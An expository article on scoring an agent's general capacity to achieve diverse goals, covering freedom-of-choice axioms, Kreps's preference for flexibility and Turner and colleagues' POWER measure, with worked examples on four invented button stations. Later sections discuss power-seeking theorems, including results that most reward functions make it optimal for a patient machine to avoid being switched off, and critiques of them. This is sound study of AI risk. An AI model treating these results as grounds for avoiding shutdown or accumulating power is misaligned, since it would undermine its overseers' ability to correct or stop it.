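# Measuring an agent's general capacity to achieve diverse goals

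## What is being measured, and four small worlds to measure it in

A capacity score is a rule that gives a number to an agent's ability to achieve many kinds of goals, without fixing one goal in advance. An agent is anything that chooses actions that affect what happens next, such as a person, an animal, a robot or a computer program. Economists and philosophers have looked for such rules to compare how much freedom of choice people have. Computer scientists want them for purposes such as building robots that explore without instructions and assistants that leave their users able to act.

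Evaluation usually starts with a known goal. A chess program should win games, so one counts its wins. This method doesn't work when nobody knows what the goal will be. Parents who save for a newborn child do not know whether she will want to study medicine or open a bakery, but they have good reason to think that money will help with either. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and give money as an example. Their opposite example is a person under physical restraint, who will find most goals harder to pursue. They are interested in future AI systems, where someone may know the environment in which a system will run without knowing exactly what it will pursue there.

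Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, design an objective for an AI system that neither knows nor guesses people's actual goals. They argue that human goals change and that nobody can reliably identify or predict them. In an older approach, the assistance game, the machine learns a person's preferences through interaction, which assumes that the person has one true set of preferences and that the machine can find it. Heitzig and Potham's objective needs only a model of how people would behave if they had a given goal and a model of cause and effect in the world. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, want a measure for recognising an AI system that is amassing power and for tracking how much power people keep as they hand tasks over.

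Communication engineers faced a similar problem. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, observed that the designer of a telegraph line does not know which message it will carry, so the line must work for every message in a set of possible messages. He measured a line's capacity by how many different signals it could carry, regardless of what they meant. Some scores of an agent's capacity use his mathematics directly.

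### States, actions, rewards and goals

Most of the scores start from the same model of the world, the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another. Sutton and Barto, in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, illustrate it with a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. Its state is its battery charge, high or low. Its actions are to search for cans, to wait for someone to bring one and, when the charge is low, to return to base to recharge. Searching on a low battery leaves the charge low with some fixed probability and otherwise drains the battery, so that somebody has to rescue the robot. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state must contain everything about the past that affects what happens next.

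A policy specifies what the agent does in each state. "Search when the charge is high, recharge when it is low" is a policy for the can-collecting robot. A reward function assigns a number to what happens, in this case 1 for every can and −3 for every rescue. Discounting makes later rewards count for less. A reward that arrives *k* steps from now is multiplied by γ<sup>*k*−1</sup>, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a can collected three steps from now is worth 0.81.

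An evaluator who doesn't know what an agent wants has no reward function for it. Turner and colleagues therefore begin with a Markov decision process that has no reward function, and ask how the agent would fare under many different ones. Other scores use goals instead. In the simplest case, a goal is the set of states that count as success. For someone at home on a winter evening, "being warm" is the set of all states in which that person sits in a heated room. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, build longer goals out of such sets. In their example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine, which means reaching a series of states in the right order, or find an engineer and report the fault. Some goals concern a whole course of events, such as never entering a certain room. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that these also become sets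 of states if each state includes a record of how the world reached it.

An agent that can serve many goals needs a goal-conditioned policy, in which the action depends on both the state and the goal. For example, a lift passenger follows such a policy when she presses the button for whichever floor she wants.

### Bits, entropy and mutual information

Scores that measure influence are in bits. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely possibilities. Shannon's example is a relay, a switch with two stable positions, which can store one bit. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possibilities, so three relays, which have eight combinations of positions, can store three bits.

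Entropy extends this to possibilities that are not equally likely. It is the average uncertainty about an outcome before anyone has seen it:

H = −Σ *p* log<sub>2</sub> *p*,

where the sum runs over the outcomes and *p* is the probability of each. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because a guess of "heads" is usually right.

Mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing reduces the entropy of another. For example, a light switch in one room might control a lamp in the next, and be equally likely to be up or down. If the wiring works, the lamp shows the switch's position, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If the wire is cut, it is 0. If the lamp is wrong one time in ten, seeing it leaves 0.47 bits of entropy in the switch's position, so the mutual information is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Mutual information doesn't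 depend on whether the connection is the one anybody wanted, so it is also 1 bit if the lamp is wired backwards and goes out whenever someone tries to turn it on.

### Situation, skill and the tendency to pursue goals

Success depends on several things that are easy to conflate in a score. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues (2025) distinguish affordances, intelligence and goal-directedness, all of which are matters of degree. Affordances are the actions available to an agent and the changes those actions can make. In their example, a person with locked-in syndrome has none and cannot act on the world, no matter how intelligent that person is. A plainer word for affordances is situation, meaning what the agent's position in the world allows. Skill is how well the agent uses that position.

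Richens and colleagues separate an agent's skill from its situation by comparing its probability of achieving a goal with the highest probability that any policy could reach in the same world. An agent meets their standard with failure rate δ if its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, for every goal up to some level of complexity. Suppose that even an ideal maintenance robot would get the machine repaired or reported in only 80% of cases, because the repair is hard and the engineer is often away. A robot that succeeds in 60% of cases then achieves three quarters of what is possible, so its δ for this goal is 0.25. It fails in 40 cases out of 100, of which 20 are due to the situation, since an ideal robot would also fail that often, and the other 20 are due to the robot.

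An agent may also have a skill but not use it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) tested language models of early 2025 on building towers from blocks. The models could measure the blocks' heights only imprecisely, but as often as they liked. Most estimated a block's height reasonably well when that was the whole task, but did much worse when the estimate was a step towards building a tower, often because they took too few measurements. Everitt and colleagues attribute this gap to a lack of goal-directedness, which they score by comparing an agent's actual performance with what it could have achieved by making full use of its abilities. An agent that measures badly but does its best can therefore be fully goal-directed and still build poor towers.

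Capacity scores mostly exclude this tendency, because they depend on what would happen *if* the agent pursued a goal. A rich recluse who wants nothing can have a high score. Skill is a harder case because some scores exclude it and others include it.

### Four stations

The four invented worlds are small enough to compute by hand and different enough to compare the scores. In each, a person stands at a station with a panel of buttons and presses one, which leads to one of four outcomes, *w*, *x*, *y* or *z*. The world ends after this single step, so discounting plays no part. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use one-step worlds of the same form in their simulations, and treat an agent's capability for an outcome as the outcome's probability under the best available action. The last four columns of the table give this probability.

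| Station | What the buttons do | *w* | *x* | *y* | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Two buttons: one surely gives *w*, the other surely gives *x* | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | Two buttons: one gives *w* or *x* with equal chance, the other *y* or *z* with equal chance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | Four buttons: all surely give *w* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | Four buttons: each gives its own outcome with probability 0.7 and each of the other three with probability 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

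The numbers in a row need not add up to 1, since each belongs to a different wish. Someone at A can get *w* or *x*, but not both. The numbers also describe only the situation, not the person's skill. A person at D who cannot read the labels and presses at random has a 0.25 chance of getting any given outcome, although the station allows a 0.7 chance, and even the most skilled person at C cannot get *y*.

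Which station makes a person most able to get what they want, when nobody knows what that is? C has twice as many buttons as A, but it makes no difference which one the person presses. The other three are harder to rank. At A, a person can be certain of getting either *w* or *x* but cannot get *y* or *z*. At B, a person can get any of the four outcomes, but the chance of getting the one they want is at most 50%. D offers a better chance than B of getting any given outcome, but a patient for whom *w* is the only medicine that works would rather be at A, or even at C.

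### Four choices behind every score

The designer of a capacity score must decide which goals to count, what weight to give each, what behaviour to assume, and how to combine the successes into one number.

The goals that a score counts make up its goal family. If the family contains only the four single outcomes, D is better than B for every goal in it. If we add the goal "either *w* or *x*", B is better for that goal, because its first button achieves it for certain, while D achieves it with a chance of 0.8. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, criticise attempts to detect goals in AI systems for assuming that one can enumerate and specify goals, and the criticism applies to any score that needs a goal family. Scores built purely on information don't need one, but they count every difference an agent can make to the world, including differences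 that nobody could care about.

The weights on the goals can matter as much as the list of goals. Turner and colleagues average over a probability distribution of reward functions, and note that if the distribution rewards only being in a certain dead end, that dead end gets the highest possible score. By the same logic, C is as good as A if everybody wants *w*. Heitzig and Potham treat all goals alike in their main proposal, but suggest that a designer could weight them by what the machine gradually learns about people.

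The table assumes a person who always finds the best button, and Turner and colleagues make the corresponding assumption in their main definition. Heitzig and Potham instead use a model of how people behave, which can include their mistakes. If a person hits the intended button nine times in ten and otherwise hits one of the others at random, her chance of getting *w* when she wants it drops from 1 to 0.9 at A and from 0.7 to 0.64 at D. It stays at 1 at C, where hitting the wrong button doesn't stop her from getting *w*.

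Adding the best chances gives A and B the same total, 2. Heitzig and Potham reject this tie because they think a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has more power than one who can choose between two coin tosses. They therefore impose a reliability preference, which makes a few dependable goals count for more than many uncertain ones with the same total probability. Someone who fears having some goals completely out of reach might prefer the opposite rule, which would put B above A. D has the largest total, 2.8, but none of its goals is certain, so its rank against A depends on how strongly the score favours reliability.

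## Counting options: the axioms of freedom of choice

The simplest capacity score is a count of the agent's options. Economists proposed it as a measure of freedom of choice, partly in reaction to how standard economic theory values a consumer's budget set, which contains every combination of goods she can afford. The theory values this set only by the combination she picks, so it counts her as no worse off if she loses every other option. In *Freedom of Choice*, Amartya Sen (1987) objected that this treats freedom purely as a means. He argued that how much freedom a person has is a different question from whether more of it would change what she chooses.

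Sen wanted economists to look at what people can do or be, such as being well nourished or moving about freely. He pointed out that many of the major modern famines happened when food was relatively plentiful and nobody had interfered with the victims' rights. Landless labourers and fishermen starved because they had lost the means of getting food. His capability approach measures what people are able to do or be, rather than their goods or satisfaction. Foster (2010) explains in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* that a person's capability set contains the different kinds of life she could lead. Two people with the same income can have different capability sets if one of them uses a wheelchair and the local buses have steps. To measure capability, one needs a way to tell which of two sets offers more.

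### Three axioms and the only ranking that fits them

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, approached the problem through axioms, which are conditions that any acceptable ranking should meet. They ranked opportunity sets. An opportunity set contains the options open to a person, who can have any one of them by choosing it. Someone who can get home on foot or by bus has the opportunity set {walk, bus}. There are three axioms:

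- Indifference between no-choice situations: all sets with a single option offer the same freedom. {walk} and {bus} are equal, because neither offers a choice.
- Strict monotonicity: two options offer more freedom than either of them alone. {walk, bus} beats {walk}.
- Independence: adding the same new option to two sets, or removing it again, doesn't change how they compare. If {walk} and {bus} are equal, so are {walk, train} and {bus, train}.

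The ranking must also be transitive, so that if one set ranks above a second and the second ranks above a third, the first ranks above the third. Pattanaik and Xu proved that only one ranking meets all these conditions. In that ranking, a set with more options always offers more freedom, and sets of the same size offer the same freedom.

The proof starts with small sets. {walk} and {train} rank equally, so by independence {walk, bus} and {train, bus} do too. {bus} and {bicycle} also rank equally, and adding the train to both shows that {train, bus} ranks equally with {train, bicycle}. So {walk, bus} ranks equally with {train, bicycle}, even though they share no options. The same argument shows that any two pairs of options rank equally. Every pair also ranks above every single option, because {walk, bus} ranks above {walk} by strict monotonicity and {walk} ranks equally with all the other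 single options.

The same reasoning works for sets of three. Since {walk, bus} beats {walk}, adding the train to both shows that {walk, bus, train} beats {walk, train}, and therefore every other pair. Since {bus, train} equals {bus, bicycle}, adding walking to both shows that {walk, bus, train} equals {walk, bus, bicycle}. Exchanging one option at a time in this way shows that all sets of three are equal. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2001), a survey of the field, uses the same steps to prove the theorem for finite sets of every size. It also credits Jones and Sugden with introducing the no-choice axiom nearly a decade before Pattanaik and Xu.

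The theorem determines only the order of the sets. Four options offer more freedom than two, but the axioms don't imply that they offer twice as much. The base-2 logarithm of the number of options (2 bits for four options, 1 bit for two) gives the same ranking. The philosopher Hillel Steiner instead divides the number of actions a person is free to take by the number on a complete list of actions, which also preserves the order as long as the list stays the same.

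Pattanaik and Xu called counting a "naive principle", although they considered each axiom plausible. Anyone who finds the result too crude has to give up at least one axiom.

Foster worked out what happens when the axioms are relaxed. If an extra option need only leave freedom no lower than before, just one other ranking becomes possible, in which all sets are equal. If, in addition, adding an option to two sets must preserve their order but removing one need not, a ranking can also count options only up to a ceiling. With a ceiling of three, for example, a third way of getting home increases a person's freedom but a fourth does not. All these rankings still depend only on the number of options, and Foster concludes that the no-choice axiom is the main reason. It makes {walk} and {bus} equal whatever walking and buses are like, so the ranking cannot reflect the quality of the options.

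### Options that nobody wants

Sen attacked the no-choice axiom with an example that Barberà and colleagues quote. He imagines wanting to walk home when his only option is to hop on one leg, and compares this with a case where his only option is to walk normally. The axiom implies that he is equally free in both cases, which he found absurd because he would never choose to hop. A similar argument counts against strict monotonicity, because permission to hop adds little to the freedom of someone who can already walk. Foster, drawing on Sen's work, compares three options that everyone considers excellent with three that everyone considers dreadful. If freedom is measured by counting options, both sets offer the same amount.

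A possible defence of the no-choice axiom is that Pattanaik and Xu, as Klemisch-Ahlert (1993) reports in *Freedom of choice*, wanted to capture the value of freedom in itself, which they thought should not depend on how useful the options are. She doubts that this justifies treating all single options alike, since one option might guarantee a person enough food and all the basic liberties, while another means starvation and severe restrictions. Without the no-choice axiom, one can rank sets of options by giving each option a positive weight and adding up the weights, and the other two axioms still hold. If walking has a weight of 5 and hopping 0.1, {walk} ranks far above {hop}. A weakness of adding weights is that 51 different ways of hopping would together outweigh walking.

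Jones and Sugden tried to account for preferences without relying on those of the person whose freedom is being measured. They considered all the preferences a reasonable person might have in the same position. An option is significant in a set if at least one such reasonable person would strictly prefer it to every other option in the set. They proposed that adding a significant option increases freedom and adding an insignificant one leaves it unchanged.

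These two principles contradict the no-choice axiom whenever all reasonable people agree that one option is better than another. Suppose they all prefer walking to hopping. Walking is then significant in {walk, hop}, so {walk, hop} offers more freedom than {hop}. By the no-choice axiom, {hop} offers as much freedom as {walk}. Hopping is insignificant, so {walk} offers as much freedom as {walk, hop}. Therefore {walk, hop} offers more freedom than itself, which is impossible.

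Which of the three to give up depends on what one wants to measure. If freedom is valuable because making hard choices develops character, the no-choice axiom makes sense, since neither {walk} nor {hop} gives anyone practice in choosing. The principle about significant options is then doubtful. As Barberà and colleagues explain, Sugden later pointed out that a person may have to think hard about three options, but not after someone adds an obviously better fourth. If the aim is to measure how able people are to get what they want, the fourth option is a clear gain. The no-choice axiom should then go, because someone who can only hop home is less able to get what any reasonable person would want than someone who can only walk.

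### Near-duplicates and diversity

A different objection applies even when every option is a good one. Suppose a commuter can take a red bus, and a blue bus starts running on the same route at the same times. By a plain count, the blue bus adds as much to her freedom as a train would. This result comes from the independence axiom. The sets {train} and {blue bus} offer equal freedom because neither gives her a choice, and independence then implies that {train, red bus} and {blue bus, red bus} offer equal freedom too, even though the red bus is a real alternative to the train and hardly one to the blue bus. Pattanaik and Xu conceded that the main failure of independence is that it ignores how similar options are.

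Klemisch-Ahlert judges freedom of choice by the range of the options instead of their number. She represents each option as a point in a space whose dimensions are measurable features, and draws the smallest convex shape that contains all the points of a set. A new option increases freedom only if it lies outside this shape. If departure time is the only dimension, a commuter who can leave at 17:00 or 22:00 has more freedom than one who can leave at 17:00, 17:01 or 17:02, because the first commuter's times span a longer interval.

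In this ranking, a new train at 19:30 would add nothing to the trains at 17:00 and 22:00, although it would be very useful to someone who finishes work at seven. Klemisch-Ahlert defends the convex shape partly on the grounds that people often choose repeatedly. Someone who alternates between a basket of apples and a basket of pears ends up with a mixture of both, so a ready-made mixed basket adds little. This works for goods that people can accumulate, but not for trains, because alternating between an early train and a late one doesn't get anyone home at a time in between.

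The economists Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe measure diversity by attributes. An attribute is a feature that some options share, such as being a bus, and each attribute has a weight. The diversity of a set is the total weight of all the attributes that at least one of its members has:

*v*(*A*) = sum of the weights of the attributes found in *A*.

An attribute counts once, no matter how many options have it. Suppose that being a train has a weight of 1, being a bus 0.9, being red 0.1 and being blue 0.1, and that the train is neither red nor blue. Each vehicle alone scores 1. The two buses together score 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.1, while the train and the red bus score 2. The no-choice axiom and strict monotonicity hold for these three vehicles, but independence fails, as it should. However, somebody has to choose the attributes and weights. If the colour of a bus had a weight of 0.9 and being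 a bus only 0.1, adding a second bus would raise the score almost as much as adding the train.

### Valuing a set by its best member under several tastes

Another reply starts from the reason why people keep options open. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considered a person who chooses a set of options today and will pick one member of it later. She cares only about what she finally gets, but doesn't yet know what her tastes will be. Larger sets are useful to her because they prepare her for more of these possible tastes. Kreps's value for a set *A* is

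*V*(*A*) = Σ<sub>*s*</sub> *p*(*s*) max<sub>*x* in *A*</sub> *u*(*x*, *s*),

where *s* runs over the possible future tastes, *p*(*s*) is the probability of each, and *u*(*x*, *s*) is the value of option *x* to someone with that taste. For each taste one finds the best member of the set, and then takes the average of these best values, weighted by probability.

Suppose our commuter is equally likely to be energetic or tired this evening. If she is energetic, walking is worth 10 to her and the bus 4. If she is tired, walking is worth 2 and the bus 8. Hopping is worth 0 either way. The set {walk} has a value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, and {bus} also has a value of 6. The set {walk, bus} has a value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 9, because she can walk when energetic and ride when tired. Adding permission to hop leaves the value at 9, and so does adding a bus in another colour, unless she cares about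 colour when energetic or when tired. The formula therefore avoids both Sen's objection and the one about near-duplicates.

Kreps showed that a ranking of sets has this form exactly when it meets two conditions. First, a set must be at least as good as each of its subsets. Second, if adding some options to a set doesn't improve it, adding them to any larger set that contains it must not improve that set either. For example, if hopping is useless to someone who can walk, it must also be useless to someone who can walk or take the bus.

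These conditions are weak, so a great many rankings have this form. Barberà and colleagues note that if no two sets are tied, the requirement about subsets is enough by itself. Even the diversity measure fits the formula if we replace each attribute with a possible taste for options that have it and make the probabilities proportional to the weights. Kreps's theorem therefore doesn't help an evaluator decide which tastes to include. A ranking of sets also doesn't show how likely the person considers each taste. If we raise the probability that the commuter is energetic from 0.5 to 0.8 and multiply the values for that mood by 0.5/0.8, its contribution to every set stays the same. If we adjust the values for the tired mood in the same way, the ranking doesn't change.

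Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, obtained a unique set of possible tastes by enriching the objects people choose between. They also allowed for people who sometimes prefer fewer options, such as a smoker who would rather have no cigarettes in the house. Nehring (1999) instead studied choices that lead to different opportunity sets depending on how the world turns out. He derived the average of best values from an axiom that favours more opportunities in expectation.

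In a 1995 note, the economist Kenneth Arrow used the same kind of average to measure freedom. As Foster describes it, Arrow assumed that the probabilities of the tastes and the values of the options are known from the start. The average then ranks all sets, and this ranking can match the one given by counting options. Suppose there are four options, worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 from most to least preferred, and all 24 orders of preference are equally likely. A single option is worth 2.5 on average, the best of two 3.33, and the best of three 3.75, while the best of all four is always worth 4. Larger sets always have a higher value, as with counting, but each further option adds less than the one before.

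For evaluators who have no probabilities, Foster proposes a more cautious comparison, in which one set offers at least as much effective freedom as another if, under every possible taste, its best member is at least as good as the other's. In his example, a film fan, Kamala, wants as much dancing and as little fighting as possible on some nights, and the reverse on others. Her two tastes rank every pair of films in opposite orders. Even so, a choice between the film with the most dancing and the one with the most fighting beats a choice between two films in the middle, because it offers her a better film in either mood. If only one taste is possible, this comparison depends entirely on the best option. If every taste is possible, one set beats another only when it contains everything in the other and more, so most pairs of sets can't be ranked. Foster completes the ranking by counting the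 options that a set makes superfluous, meaning those that are never better than everything in the set. When every taste is possible, this again amounts to counting the set's members. Pattanaik and Xu's rule is therefore reasonable for an evaluator who knows nothing about what people might want, but it makes no use of anything the evaluator does know.

### What counts as an option

All these rules start from a list of options that someone has to draw up. Barberà and colleagues describe a man who cannot become a footballer, either because he has a physical handicap or because the state bars black people from the teams. His opportunity set is the same in both cases, although the second involves a wrong that the first does not. The reason makes no difference to a measure of what he can achieve.

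A harder problem arises when the result depends on other people's choices, so that a person can choose an action but not an outcome. Barberà and colleagues knew of no published work that showed how to define an opportunity set in such a case. *Power and freedom in mechanisms* (Basteck and Lojkine, 2025) offers a definition for a class of systems, including some voting rules, in which nobody gains by misreporting their preferences. A person's menu is the set of outcomes she could bring about by varying the preferences she reports while everyone else's reports stay fixed. In a yes-or-no vote, a voter whose vote decides the result has the menu {Yes, No}. If the other votes already settle the result, her menu contains only one outcome, even though she can still vote either way.

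That voter is in the same position as a person at station C, where four buttons all lead to *w*. The table gives four ways of counting options at the stations.

| Station | Buttons | Buttons with different effects | Outcomes the person can be sure of getting | Outcomes the person has some chance of getting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

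C scores 4 if we count buttons as options, level with D and above A and B, but only 1 if we count outcomes, which puts it below A. Pattanaik and Xu's theorem applies equally well to either list, so the axioms don't determine which is right. Outcomes are the better choice for measuring what people can achieve, because the three extra buttons at C don't let anyone achieve anything more.

Counting outcomes also requires deciding which of them are different. Basteck and Lojkine treat two outcomes as the same for a person if she would be indifferent between them under every preference she might have. If *w* is a cup of tea, each of the four buttons at C might deliver it in a cup of a different colour. C then offers one outcome if nobody could care about the colour and four if somebody might. Describing outcomes in more detail can therefore raise the count, and even the simplest score depends on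 a view of what people could want.

Counting works less well when outcomes depend on chance. Nobody at B or D can be sure of any particular outcome, so both score 0 on guaranteed outcomes, below C. Both score 4 on possible outcomes, although D gives a better chance of every one of them. Counting the buttons with different effects puts D above B, but only because D has more buttons. If a fifth station had four buttons, each giving its own outcome with probability 0.28 and each of the others with probability 0.24, it would score 4, the same as D. Yet choosing the right button there would raise the chance of success only to 0.28, from 0.25 when pressing at random. Its buttons are near-duplicates, like the red bus and the blue bus. To separate this station from D, a score has to use the probabilities themselves. Kreps's average does this when each future taste is a wish for one outcome, and Heitzig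 and Potham's individual power does it by adding up chances of success instead of whole options.

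## Averaging the best achievable result over many goals

Turner and colleagues propose a score called POWER, capitalized to distinguish it from the everyday word. It extends Kreps's average of best values to worlds that unfold over many steps, replacing tastes with reward functions and options with policies. If a reward function is drawn at random, and the agent learns which one it is and then acts optimally, POWER is the agent's average result over all possible draws.

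### From reward functions to a number

The definition is

POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over *R* of [*V*<sub>*R*</sub>(*s*) − *R*(*s*)],

where *s* is the agent's present state, *R* is a reward function that gives every state a number, and *V*<sub>*R*</sub>(*s*) is the total discounted reward that an optimal agent collects from *s* onwards. The average runs over a probability distribution of reward functions, which the evaluator has to choose.

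Discounting starts from the present state, so that state's reward counts in full and the next state's reward is weighted by γ. Turner and colleagues subtract *R*(*s*) because the agent has no control over its present state. Being in a highly rewarded state is lucky, but it doesn't by itself make the agent able to achieve anything.

The remaining weights, γ + γ<sup>2</sup> + γ<sup>3</sup> and so on, add up to γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 when γ is 0.9 and 99 when γ is 0.99. Without a correction, a patient agent would score far higher than an impatient one in the same place, and the total would grow without limit as γ approached 1. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ makes the weights add up to 1, so POWER is a weighted average of future rewards, and it lies between 0 and 1 if all rewards do.

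The averaging comes after the agent has found the best policy for each reward function. If each state's reward were an independent random number between 0 and 1, and the agent had to pick one policy before the rewards were drawn, every policy would score 0.5 on average. POWER rises above 0.5 only because the agent can choose a different policy for each reward function.

Turner and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can enter one of two rooms or shut down for good. The right-hand room has two spots, and the agent can stay at either or move between them. Its POWER there is 0.67, the average of the larger of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The left-hand room also has two spots, but the agent cannot stay at one of them. If that spot has the higher reward, the agent can collect it only every other step, which lowers its POWER at the other spot to 0.59 when γ = 0.9. In the shutdown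 state, its POWER is 0.5 because the agent has no choices left.

### POWER at the four stations

To fit the stations into this model, suppose a person stays in whichever outcome the button produces and receives its reward at every step. The discount factor then cancels out, and POWER is the average value of the best button. If each outcome's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the largest of *n* rewards is *n*/(*n* + 1) on average.

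- At A, the person takes the larger of two draws, which averages 2/3.
- At B, each button is worth the mean of two draws. Such means cluster around 0.5, so the better of the two averages only 0.617.
- At C, every button is worth the same single draw, which averages 0.5.
- At D, each button is worth 0.1 times the sum of all four rewards plus 0.6 times the reward of its own outcome. The sum averages 2 and the largest reward 0.8, so POWER is 0.1 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.68.

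The table compares these values with a simpler score, the average chance of success over the four goals "get *w*", "get *x*", "get *y*" and "get *z*".

| Station | POWER | Average chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.667 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.617 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| D | 0.68 | 0.7 |

POWER ranks A above B, which were tied, and almost eliminates the gap between A and D, because it counts second-best results. A person at A who most wants *y* can still pick the better of *w* and *x*, but under the simpler score she fails. The simpler score is POWER for a different distribution, in which one outcome, equally likely to be any of the four, has a reward of 1 and the others have 0.

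C scores 0.5 although an agent there can't influence anything. An average outcome is worth 0.5 with these rewards, so the choices at A add only 0.167 and those at D 0.18. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, rejects POWER partly for this reason. He argues that a measure of power should track the ability to change outcomes and shouldn't depend on the value of the outcomes within reach.

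### The theorem on symmetries

Some distribution of rewards favours almost any state one cares to name. Turner and colleagues therefore looked for comparisons that hold for most distributions.

For example, a robot at a fork is rewarded only for where it ends up. The left path leads to a single end state, *off*. The right path leads to a room where it can choose between two end states, *p* and *q*. The rewards 5, 2 and 1 can be assigned to these three states in six ways. Going left is best in the two cases where *off* gets the 5, and going right is best in the other four. The split is the same for any three different rewards.

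In general, one state contains a copy of another if swapping the names of some states in pairs turns everything the agent could do from the second into something it can do from the first. Reassigning the rewards among the states produces different versions of a distribution of reward functions. Turner and colleagues prove that, for any distribution, the first state has more POWER than the second in at least as many of these versions as it has less. In their proof, swapping the names turns every version that favours the second state into one that favours the first, and no two versions turn into the same one.

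A similar result holds for optimal actions. If one action opens up a copy of everything that another action opens up, and the agent can reach those states in no other way, the first action is optimal for at least as many versions of the reward function. For very patient agents, the long-run patterns of behaviour within reach matter most. When a ghost catches the player in Pac-Man, the game enters a "game over" state that never changes, while a living player can still reach thousands of other long-run patterns. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal for a patient player to stay alive, even though most of them are nothing like the game's own score. Turner and colleagues likewise conclude that most reward functions make it optimal for a patient machine to avoid being switched off.

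The condition is hard to meet. Of the six pairs of stations, only A and C satisfy it, because A offers C's sure outcome and a second one. Renaming cannot turn a sure outcome into a coin toss, so the theorem cannot rank A against B or D.

Higher POWER on a path also doesn't mean that more goals favour taking it. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes a choice between two paths. The upper path leads to a lottery over three outcomes, with chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The lower path offers a choice of two lotteries over the same outcomes, with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 or of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The lower path therefore contains a copy of the upper one, with the first two outcomes swapped, plus an extra lottery. Yet the upper path is best for every agent that prefers the first outcome to the second, and the lower path is best for every agent with the opposite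 preference, so if goals are random, each path is best half the time. With uniform rewards, POWER is 0.5 on the upper path and 0.53 on the lower, because the extra lottery raises the expected reward of agents that would have taken the lower path anyway.

Turner and colleagues constructed another small world in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 0.75 and another to a state with a POWER of 0.67, but the second action is optimal with probability 2/3. Similarly, a railway hub can offer a traveller more connections than any other station but be a detour for most destinations.

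### What the theorem leaves open about trained systems

The theorem is about optimal policies in worlds with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to carry over to other cases, but note that learned policies are rarely optimal and that in many real tasks the agent can observe only part of the world. They state that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI systems would seek power.

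*The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that Turner himself has argued that trained policies do not optimise reward. If he is right, facts about what would be optimal under most reward functions don't directly predict what a trained system will do. The paper also describes a later result on learned goals, in which Krakovna and Kramár argue that an agent whose goal is compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in new situations.

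Turner also tried to drop the assumption of optimal play. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) considers decision-makers with an adjustable setting, such as the reward function on which a system trains. A decision-maker is retargetable if changing the setting can redirect its choice from a small set of outcomes to a larger one. In one example, the setting is a number from 1 to 6, and the decision-maker chooses *A* if the number is 1 and *B* otherwise. It doesn't evaluate which outcome is best, yet five of its six settings lead to *B*. A decision-maker that always chooses *A* is not retargetable, so the paper's result doesn't apply to it. The mathematics cannot show whether training makes real systems retargetable in this sense.

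### POWER on a grid

Experiments with gridworlds have shown which states have high POWER in cases where the theorem doesn't rank them. A gridworld is a simulated floor of square cells. At each step, the agent moves to a neighbouring cell or stays where it is. The experimenters gave each cell a reward drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, computed the optimal policy, and averaged the results over many draws.

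On a three-by-three grid, the centre has the most POWER and the corners have the least. The reason is easiest to see for an agent that cares only about its next step. From the centre, it can choose among five cells, including its own, and the largest of five rewards drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 averages 0.83. From the middle of an edge it can choose among four cells, for an average of 0.8, and from a corner it can choose among three, for an average of 0.75.

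In a maze, a short-sighted agent (γ = 0.01) has the most POWER at junctions, less in corridors and the least at dead ends. All junctions score about the same, wherever they are. For a far-sighted agent (γ = 0.99), POWER peaks at a few cells near the middle of the maze. One junction near the edge is at least 10 steps from the farthest corner, while a central one is within 7 steps of every cell. This difference matters only to an agent that cares about distant rewards. The experimenters found the same shift on an irregular grid of 220 cells.

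These peaks are smaller than they look on a coloured map. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move back and forth between two states, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ. For the far-sighted agent, neighbouring cells therefore differ by at most 0.01. Its starting point hardly matters because it can walk to the best cell from anywhere. Every move in these grids can also be undone, so they can test whether POWER is higher in central positions, but not how irreversible choices affect it.

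### Objections to the distribution over rewards

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that the theorem relies too heavily on counting permutations. He objects that it assumes almost nothing about the people who design AI systems. The count only shows what would happen if designers used no judgement, but we want to know how systems will behave given the choices designers actually make.

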